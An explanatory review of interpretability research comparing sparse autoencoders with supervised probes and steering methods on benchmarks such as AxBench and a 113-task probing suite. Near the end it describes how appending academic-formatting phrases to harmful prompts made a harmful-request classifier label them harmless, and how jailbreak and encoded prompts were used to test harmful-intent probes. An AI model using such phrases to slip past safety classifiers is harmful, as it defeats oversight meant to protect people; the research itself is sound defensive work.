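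Taking the concepts from an SAE's own catalogue helps the SAE, because each concept has a latent that supposedly represents it, whereas a user's concept might have none. But the catalogue's descriptions can be wrong. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "root", but its description says "mathematical terms". If GPT-4o mini writes examples about integrals, the latent will stay inactive and the SAE will fail, even though its dictionary may be fine. The supervised methods avoid this problem because they learn from examples generated to fit the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAE's poor results.

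### Detection

Each method scores the tokens of a passage, and the passage's score is computed from the token scores. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four layers. ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), a method by Wu and colleagues, trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering. The bag-of-words classifier counts words and does not use the model's activations.

| Method | AUROC |
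|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries and differ only in which latent stands for the concept. The share of the gap to DiffMean that disappears when labels choose the latent is

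(0.917 − 0.695) / (0.942 − 0.695) = 0.222 / 0.247 ≈ 0.90

About nine tenths of the SAE's deficit at detection came from using the wrong latent (82% to 95% across the four layers), and the dictionary usually contained another that worked much better. The remaining gap of 0.025 is small enough that it could depend on the dataset, so the larger probing suites are a better test of it.

A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, scores 0.914. The label-chosen latent scores about the same, and DiffMean scores only 0.028 higher. Wu and colleagues say that the bag-of-words classifier exploits statistical biases in generated text. The set-up suggests one such bias. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier can partly tell them apart by which model wrote them. The hard negatives limit this, since GPT-4o mini wrote those too, but they appear only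 in the test set. Any method fitted to the training examples can pick up such clues, including choosing a latent by its labels, whereas choosing a latent by its description can't. Some of the 0.222 may therefore come from learning how the data were made.

Most concepts are rare in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, leaving about 1% of the passages positive, and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are right with the share of positives found. DiffMean's F1 fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79, while F1 for the SAE latents chosen by description fell from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32. Training pushes SAE latents to be inactive on most text, so this is a poor result for them, and it matters to anyone who wants to search a large corpus using published descriptions. The paper does not report these F1 scores for the latents chosen using labels.

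### Steering

For steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while a method edits its activations. GPT-4o mini then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen print some steered answers with their ratings. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. That earned 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question.

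For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. The table includes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes the model by training small added matrices. The last column gives the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE latent chosen by description, counting ties as half.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of four layers | Wins against SAE |
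|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

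Supervision alone does not ensure better steering than an SAE. The linear probe had the same 144 examples as DiffMean and detected concepts about equally well, yet it steered worse than an SAE latent picked by its description. DiffMean beat the SAE by only 0.074 on a scale that runs to 2, and on only 59% of the concepts. Prompting, fine-tuning and ReFT-r1 beat it by large margins. Choosing the SAE latent with labels greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

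The training objective seems to matter more than whether a method uses labels. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared several ways of finding a vector to add at a single layer with the same strength at every token. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean's vector scored 0.322, a vector trained to make the desired responses more likely scored 0.633, and one trained to reproduce the activations caused by a successful steering prompt scored 0.903. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector trained on likelihood did better than the one trained on activations, scoring 0.504 against 0.311. Still, the 9B result shows that adding one vector can steer well across the 500 concepts, so the SAE's score of 0.191 on that model was not the limit of what a single direction can do.

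Some low scores in *AxBench* also reflect tuning. The supervised steering vector is trained on the likelihood of the positive responses, much like ReFT-r1, but it scored almost nothing. For methods that can both detect and steer, Wu and colleagues chose settings based on detection scores for ten concepts, which may have suited this method badly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, reran 23 methods on the *AxBench* concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, they found that the same kind of vector raised the concept rating by 0.71, about as much as ReFT-r1, but reduced relevance and fluency more.

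The SAE was also at a disadvantage on Gemma-2-2B, where Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base model because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. They steered by adding the latent's decoder column to the activation, whereas most of Anthropic's work had fixed the latent at a chosen value. They also tested fixing the latent, but that averaged 0.088, compared with 0.165 for adding the column.

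### What the labels cost

If labels were expensive, the SAE's weaker scores might be a fair price for doing without them. Wu and colleagues report that each generated example cost less than $0.00006. For a single concept, the upper limit is

144 × $0.00006 ≈ $0.009

and for 16,000 concepts with separate negatives it would be

16,000 × 144 × $0.00006 ≈ $138

The real figure is about half of that, because the concepts share their negative examples. Wu and colleagues' dataset for 16,000 Gemma-2-9B concepts has 1,152,216 examples (72 positives per concept plus 216 others), so it cost at most about $69 to generate.

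The model still has to process these examples, which average about 79 tokens each and total 91 million tokens. At two operations per parameter and token, a 9-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which takes under five hours on an accelerator that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. At $1.20 to $2 an hour, that adds less than $10. DiffMean needs no further computation, so 16,000 DiffMean directions cost less than $80 in total. ReFT-r1 costs more because it trains each direction by gradient descent. Under the same assumptions, it would cost somewhere between $100 and $1,300 for the 3 to 24 passes through the data that Wu and colleagues tried.

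Google DeepMind reported that training Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations. At the same speed and prices, that would cost $210,000 to $350,000, excluding the cost of producing and storing the activations. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, so the average SAE cost roughly $500 to $900. For a single layer, a DiffMean dictionary is therefore several times cheaper than an SAE, while a ReFT-r1 dictionary may cost about as much. The difference is much larger when covering every layer, because one pass through the model provides the activations DiffMean needs at all layers, while each layer needs its own SAE.

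Labels for one concept cost less than a cent, and a public SAE is free if one already exists for the model, so cost gives little reason to choose one method over the other. Cost matters more when no SAE exists, since training one to find a few named concepts would be hard to justify.

A user with no labelled examples still has a supervised alternative to SAEs. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to turn a concept's description directly into a ReFT-r1 direction, and kept the 500 test concepts out of its training. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the generated directions reached a detection AUROC of 0.945 and a steering score of 0.415, compared with 0.755 and 0.151 for SAE latents chosen using the same descriptions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the generated directions scored 0.965 and 0.466, and the SAE latents scored 0.631 and 0.191. This comparison is more damaging for SAEs than the one with DiffMean,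 because neither method had labels for the concept being tested.

These sums leave out the work of supplying the list of 16,000 concepts, which Wu and colleagues took from the descriptions of SAE latents. A language model could probably have written a list, but it might not have been the same one.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The most direct reply to *AxBench*'s steering results is that the benchmark picked latents by the wrong property. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that change what the model writes. They first find the 20 tokens a latent promotes most by multiplying its decoder column, after the usual normalisation, by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating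 tokens that appear among these 20.

To get the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly. They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. It needs no examples of the concept and takes about one run of the model per latent.

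In Gemma-2-2B, one latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent at layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues found that few latents score high on both measures, and that input scores are high mainly in early layers and output scores in late ones. This is a good explanation for why using labels to choose latents didn't help the SAE to steer, because a latent that detects a concept well often doesn't promote it in the output.

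They then steered Gemma-2-9B on the *AxBench* concepts, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but part of it did not come from their filter. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before they removed any latents, which is three quarters of the total gain. At layer 20, that share is a little under a third. The filter itself added 0.25 at layer 20 and 0.08 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rise before filtering may be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. In either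 case, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean might also have scored higher in a new run, but they compare the new SAE scores with the old scores for those two methods.

Each latent in *AxBench* stands for one concept, so the filter also removes concepts from the average. In a random sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. Layer 20 is just under halfway through Gemma-2-9B, in the part of the model where output scores were mostly near zero, so the stricter threshold of 0.1 probably removed many concepts there. The SAE doesn't help a user who asks for one of these. A fair comparison would need ReFT-r1's score on the remaining concepts, which may be easier for every method. The filter is still useful for identifying latents that are not worth trying, with little effort and no labels.

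### Using more than one latent

*AxBench* also assumes that one latent should carry the whole concept. If an SAE splits a concept across several latents, any one of them will be weak at detecting or steering it. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with large sets of latents instead. They ran the model on positive and negative examples, ranked the latents by statistics such as the difference in mean activity, and added up the decoder columns of the top-ranked ones, weighted by their activity. The method therefore uses labels both to choose the latents and to weight them, and they could compare it with DiffMean and a linear probe built from the same examples.

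The table shows the percentage of steering attempts that succeeded at changing sentiment and at reducing toxic language. The SAE row uses latents ranked by their difference in mean activity.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, detoxification | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| DiffMean | 45.0 | 67.9 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
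| Linear probe | 47.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Many SAE latents | 59.7 | 80.8 | 46.9 | 73.8 |

With the same examples, passing the difference through the SAE worked better than using it directly. Equal supervision therefore favored the SAE, unlike in most of the comparisons of learned masks in *MIB*. The SAE may have helped because dropping the latents with small differences removes noise from the mean. Its advantage was large in Llama-2-7B and modest in Gemma-2-2B. On a third task, where a model's memory conflicts with its prompt, DiffMean beat this SAE method in Gemma-2-2B by 60.3 to 58.5. The SAE method's text was also somewhat less fluent on sentiment in Llama-2-7B. The experiment shows that SAEs can improve on DiffMean, which was a weak steering method in *AxBench*, but it doesn't compare them with prompting or ReFT-r1.

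Liu and colleagues also found that the highest-ranked latents are not always the best ones to steer with. When they kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 50 to 150, some of the resulting sets beat the original top 100. Adding latents that point in similar directions to the top ones usually helped a little, as expected if the SAE had split a concept among them.

### Relabelling latents from Stack Exchange

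Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active and predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored each pairing of a latent and a tag by F1, adjusted so that rare and common tags could be compared. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best pairs from each forum.

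They steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing the values of these latents. On several forums, the overall score came close to *AxBench*'s LoRA reference (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31). On the concept rating alone, steering closed most of the remaining gap to prompting, so the new names usually described what the latents did to the text.

Several results suggest the improvement is real. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results much like those of Wu and colleagues, so a more lenient judge is unlikely to explain the improvement. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on another layer and the remaining forums. Removing the output-score test made only a modest difference, so latents chosen mostly by correlation with a tag did steer. This fits poorly with the sharp division between input and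 output latents that Arad and colleagues describe. Part of the reason may be that the two layers used here, 17 and 32 out of 42, are not early ones.

The result doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards a concept that somebody asks for. The dictionaries have about 131,000 latents, so even 100 tags would give 13 million possible pairs, and the procedure keeps the 50 for which the dictionary happened to contain a good match. The experiment starts with the latents and derives the concepts from them, whereas *AxBench* scores the method on every concept in a list fixed beforehand. To measure coverage, one would draw up a list of tags in advance and report the share for which the SAE has a latent that steers well.

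In an ablation, Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected latents their old Neuronpedia descriptions back, and these latents still steered better than random ones. So bad descriptions were only part of the problem in *AxBench*. Some latents steer better than others, and the procedure finds them.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, over 20 values and 20 instructions. Wu and colleagues state that they too chose the strength for each concept in *AxBench*, but they had only five instructions to choose it with, so their choice was noisier. The difference is therefore one of degree, though Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one strength for all latents.

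The comparison with LoRA is doubtful for two reasons. First, nobody ran LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, which seem to be easier concepts than Neuronpedia's descriptions. "Baseball" is simpler than "Layout attributes in a UI design context", and prompting also scored higher on the tags. Second, the original LoRA score was low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a tuned LoRA on the *AxBench* concepts for Gemma-2-2B, where Wu and colleagues got about 0.64. If tuning helps as much in the larger model, coming close to the original LoRA score there is less impressive than it seemed.

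Errors by the judge, GPT-4o mini, may hide some successes. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a "training" latent made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle through exercise. In another, a "Spain" latent made it write a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both outputs zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another. The procedure's failure on Llama-3.1-8B is a larger problem for the reply, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer that model well with Llama Scope's SAEs.

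### Newer scores on the same concepts

Supervised steering has improved faster than SAE steering since *AxBench* appeared. Members of the *AxBench* team raised the score of a single trained vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.630 to 0.892 by training it on preferences between responses. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the concept. A-PSR, by Heyman and Vandeputte, edits every layer and learns to reproduce what a steering prompt does to the activations, including how the prompt's effect varies from token to token. The table gives scores at layer 20, except for the tuned LoRA, which is not tied to a layer.

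| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| SAE latents with high output scores, on the remaining concepts | – | 0.546 |
| Best supervised direction at one layer | 0.618 | 0.903 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Tuned LoRA | 0.914 | – |

The rows come from different runs, and the new run at layer 31 changed the SAE's score by 0.25. But the gap between the best supervised direction in Gemma-2-9B and the filtered SAE was larger than that. The supervised direction scored 0.36 higher while covering all 500 concepts. HyperSteer particularly weakens the defence of SAEs as a tool that needs no labels, because HyperSteer's users also supply only a description.

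These scores capture damage only when it lowers relevance or fluency. Yang and colleagues also measured other losses, including in mathematics, general knowledge and safety. They generated new training data in which one model wrote both the positive and the negative answer to each instruction, which removes the difference in authorship that may have helped the supervised methods in *AxBench*. Every activation-editing method that brought out the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. A-PSR, for example, raised the concept rating by 1.2 to 1.3 points, more than prompting did, but caused larger losses elsewhere. Methods that do not train on the model's output, such as DiffMean and the SAE, generally had worse trade-offs than those that do. In a comparison across languages in Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues left out every method that improved the overall English score by less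 than 0.1. DiffMean improved it enough to be included, but the linear probe and both ways of choosing an SAE latent are missing from the results.

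## Classification with probes on many datasets

A small detection gap remained in *AxBench* when labels were used to choose the latent. More varied tasks can show whether it persists. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks and gave the SAE the same labelled examples as the competing methods.

### A toolkit with and without SAE probes

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, ranging from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20, and each probe used only the activation at the text's last token.

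To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues computed for every latent i

dᵢ = | mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples |

and kept the k latents with the largest dᵢ. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents. With k at 16 or 128 and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, this makes six SAE probes. The five competing methods worked on the activation itself: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

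The researchers expected the SAE to do worse than an ordinary probe when training data was plentiful, because its latents leave out the reconstruction error. They hoped it would do better when data was poor. An ordinary probe uses 3,584 coordinates, so it can easily separate a few dozen examples by accident. A probe limited to 16 latents is less likely to do so, which is an advantage if the concept is among those 16.

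They tested this with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". A user with several methods picks the one with the best score on validation data, which is held back from training, and then applies it to the test data. The value of the SAE probes is the difference they make to that user:

gain = test AUROC of the method picked from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the method picked from baselines alone

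The rule matters because if researchers instead picked the best method by its test score, adding more methods could never lower the result and would often raise it by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues report that they were misled in this way on some very noisy datasets.

The rule can also count against the SAE. With 1,024 examples, about 205 serve as validation data, and an AUROC near 0.9 measured on 205 examples has a standard error of about 0.02. Adding six probes to a toolkit of five gives a mediocre one more chances to score highest by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probes still did worse on average. However, they helped the SAE slightly by using test scores, averaged over all the datasets, to choose which SAEs and values of k to use.

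### Results in five conditions

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Picked on 14 of 113 tasks; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No average gain at any ratio |
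| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data either had wrong labels or included none of the altered texts, and so would have misled the user.

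The toolkit picked SAE probes fairly often, on up to 40 datasets in some settings. The count means little where data was scarcest, because many methods had perfect validation scores there and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. More importantly, choosing SAE probes did not raise the average test score. The overall result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope in the four conditions tested, although SAE probes did noticeably better on a few datasets than they had in Gemma.

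Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs with more latents were no better for probing, but SAEs that allow more latents to be active at once were better.

### A latent for "living room" in English

One of the 113 tasks is to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent in the 131,000-latent dictionary nearly solves it, with an AUROC of 0.99, and its generated description is "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one.

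Training on English examples doesn't push a probe built on this latent to use other latents, because the problem never appears in those examples. A logistic regression on the full activation spreads its weights over thousands of coordinates, so it may also pick up weaker signals of meaning that languages share. Favoring a few latents can therefore make a probe less robust, even though it was supposed to make it more robust.

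Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes fail on altered texts because they rely on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they took the top eight latents, had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by the relevance of their descriptions, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. AUROC on the altered texts rose by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question, but did not improve for identifying politicians. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by altering the texts. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. A latent described as detecting laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last for "living room", scored 0.648 on the French texts, slightly above the "living room" latent.

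The latent is not clearly defective, since Gemma may well have a separate feature for the English phrase. In that case, the SAE found a real feature that does not match the labeled concept. Either way, the SAE is the worse choice for a user who wants a classifier that works in French.

### Reading the whole text

Two earlier reports had been more favourable to SAEs, and both used latents from every token rather than only the last. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and max-pooled the latents, taking each one's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. The classifiers that used latents matched or slightly beat those that used raw activations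 when tested on synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on human prompts.

Their most interesting result came from prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On these prompts, the latents scored 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90, the reverse of the "living room" result. The results may differ because this dictionary had been trained on text with a lot of extra biology, and because pooling gave the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, so it depended less on any one of them.

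But max-pooling suits latents much better than it suits raw activations. A latent's maximum records whether it was active anywhere in the text, whereas a neuron is active almost everywhere, so its maximum over a long prompt means little. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the baseline a better way to read the whole text, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ·v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of hₜ·q over all tokens t

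The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe reads from that token. The comparison used 60 randomly chosen datasets.

| SAE probes read | Baselines read | Share of datasets on which the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent improvement from pooling disappeared once the baselines could pool too. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, which suggests that the count excludes some of the 60 datasets. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% may come from only about five datasets, though the SAE lost on the great majority of datasets in every row.

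Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported the clearest win for SAEs. They summed each latent's activity over all tokens, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the entire dictionary. On detecting toxic text in several languages, this scored an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations. However, that probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used the whole text. Even with all the latents, classifiers trained on English lost 15% to 20% of their F1 on Spanish, Russian and German.

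Gallifant and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Kantamneni's group may come from how each selected latents, or from the task. When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced pooled activity with zeros and ones, their scores fell. But they pooled by maximum rather than by sum and kept only 128 latents, so the test wasn't an exact replication. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that both groups examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. Separating the causes would require both groups to use the same model, data, latents and classifier.

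That caution is sensible, but Kantamneni and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they are the only group of the three to test SAE probes against a baseline that learns how to combine information from the whole text. Running the same baseline on Gallifant's toxicity data would do much to resolve the dispute.

### Finding errors in the datasets

SAE latents were more useful for inspecting the data than for classifying it. For example, one latent in the million-latent dictionary seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Some of the sentences that activated it, such as "He will can go", were labelled grammatical in CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier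 check.

They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the models' votes. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single latent did best, a probe on 128 latents came second, and logistic regression on raw activations was well behind. This is the study's best result for SAEs, but it shows less than it seems to. All three had about the same accuracy on the full test set. If g is a classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled sentences and b its accuracy on the mislabelled ones, then

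overall accuracy = 0.75 g + 0.25 b

so if two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, the one with the higher b must have a lower g. The latent's advantage on the mislabelled quarter came with a disadvantage on the rest. A classifier that follows the original labels less closely will tend to show this pattern whether or not it knows more about grammar.

The votes are questionable as well. One of the sentences that most strongly activated the latent is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which the three models also labelled ungrammatical, although it is correct English with an unusual word order. CoLA has many such sentences because its examples come from the linguistics literature, so the latent and the voting models may both treat unusual sentences as ungrammatical. "He will can go" does look like a real labelling error, but logistic regression on raw activations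 found errors of this kind too.

Latents also exposed shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label but are unrelated to the concept. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responds mostly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In three tasks about the topic of a news story, a latent that seems to track text length scored about 0.99, so a high score on those tasks is no evidence that a method can detect the topic.

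Anthropic's group showed that such a discovery can have practical consequences. They noticed that their classifier treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. When they added phrases like "Aim for 2000 words, with research quotes/links" to 300 harmful prompts, both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations labeled nearly all of the prompts harmless. Phrases found by looking at individual neurons, mostly expressions of thanks, were far less effective.

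Individual neurons are a weak alternative, though. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary logistic regression for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks, so the baseline revealed the same shortcut. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their forum post about the study, adds two points in the SAE's favour. Finding these problems was considerably easier with SAEs, because Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples, and the baseline might miss a shortcut that was only the second or third strongest influence on the classifier. Neither point concerns accuracy, and the 113-dataset comparison doesn't measure either.

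### The choice of layer

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. A commenter on the forum post argued that even a perfect SAE, with every feature of the model in its dictionary and no reconstruction error, might lose under these conditions. The model may represent a concept clearly at some other layer and only indirectly at layer 20. It may not represent some concepts linearly at any layer, such as whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. And a complex concept may combine more features than the k latents the probe can use. In each case, a baseline can still combine many weakly related signals, which a probe on a few latents cannot do.

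The person who replied in the thread accepted that using one layer for every task somewhat favours the baselines, but would be surprised if this made a big difference. To fix this, the reader proposed adding every method at several layers to the toolkit and using the validation data to choose among them. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer, so this would be feasible.

Existing evidence suggests that layer 20 was not an especially bad choice for the SAE. Gallifant and colleagues tried layers 9, 20 and 31 of the same model, and SAE latents usually did best at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, the baselines' best layer was only slightly better than the others. But these results are averages, and the objection is about individual tasks that have a different best layer.

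The other two parts of the objection are stronger, but only against the claim that SAE latents are not the model's own units. If a concept combines hundreds of features, a few latents would classify it poorly even with a perfect dictionary, and a user who wants to detect that concept should still choose the ordinary probe. The data partly fit this explanation, since scores on almost all of the datasets kept rising as k increased.

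One way to address the objection is to test on artificial data in which every feature is known to be present. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), logistic regression detected such features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A badly chosen layer or a missing concept could not have caused this gap, so an imperfect dictionary can produce one by itself.

### Detecting harmful intent

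In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a close study of one task that mattered to them, using probes to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. They were mainly interested in prompts unlike those in the training data, where they expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to be less likely to rely on shortcuts.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different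 jailbreaks and different harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as repeating it in capitals.

The probes used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The original Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on conversations in which the model replies, so the team suspected that they lacked features specific to chat. They trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuned the originals on it, with several variations. All the chat-trained SAEs performed about equally well and better than the originals, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to an ordinary linear probe.

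That linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they also did nearly perfectly on new in-distribution prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations to see whether the SAE had lost the relevant information. The table gives the resulting loss compared with a probe on the original activations.

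| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on familiar kinds of prompt | Loss out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the probe's chance of ranking a harmless out-of-distribution prompt above a harmful one rises from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. But performance drops very little on familiar prompts, so it is also possible that the reconstruction still contains the information and the probe learns a direction that works only on the kinds of prompt it was trained on. Training a probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

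The SAE also contributed to the linear probe's success. When the team inspected the best latents for an early version of the data, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and generalised less well.

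The team suspects a mixture of explanations for the SAE's failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features, or the dictionary may lack some of the features it needs. Shortcuts may also have their own latents, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't make it more likely to use the real signal. The first explanation would make SAEs less useful for this task without implying a flaw in the dictionary.

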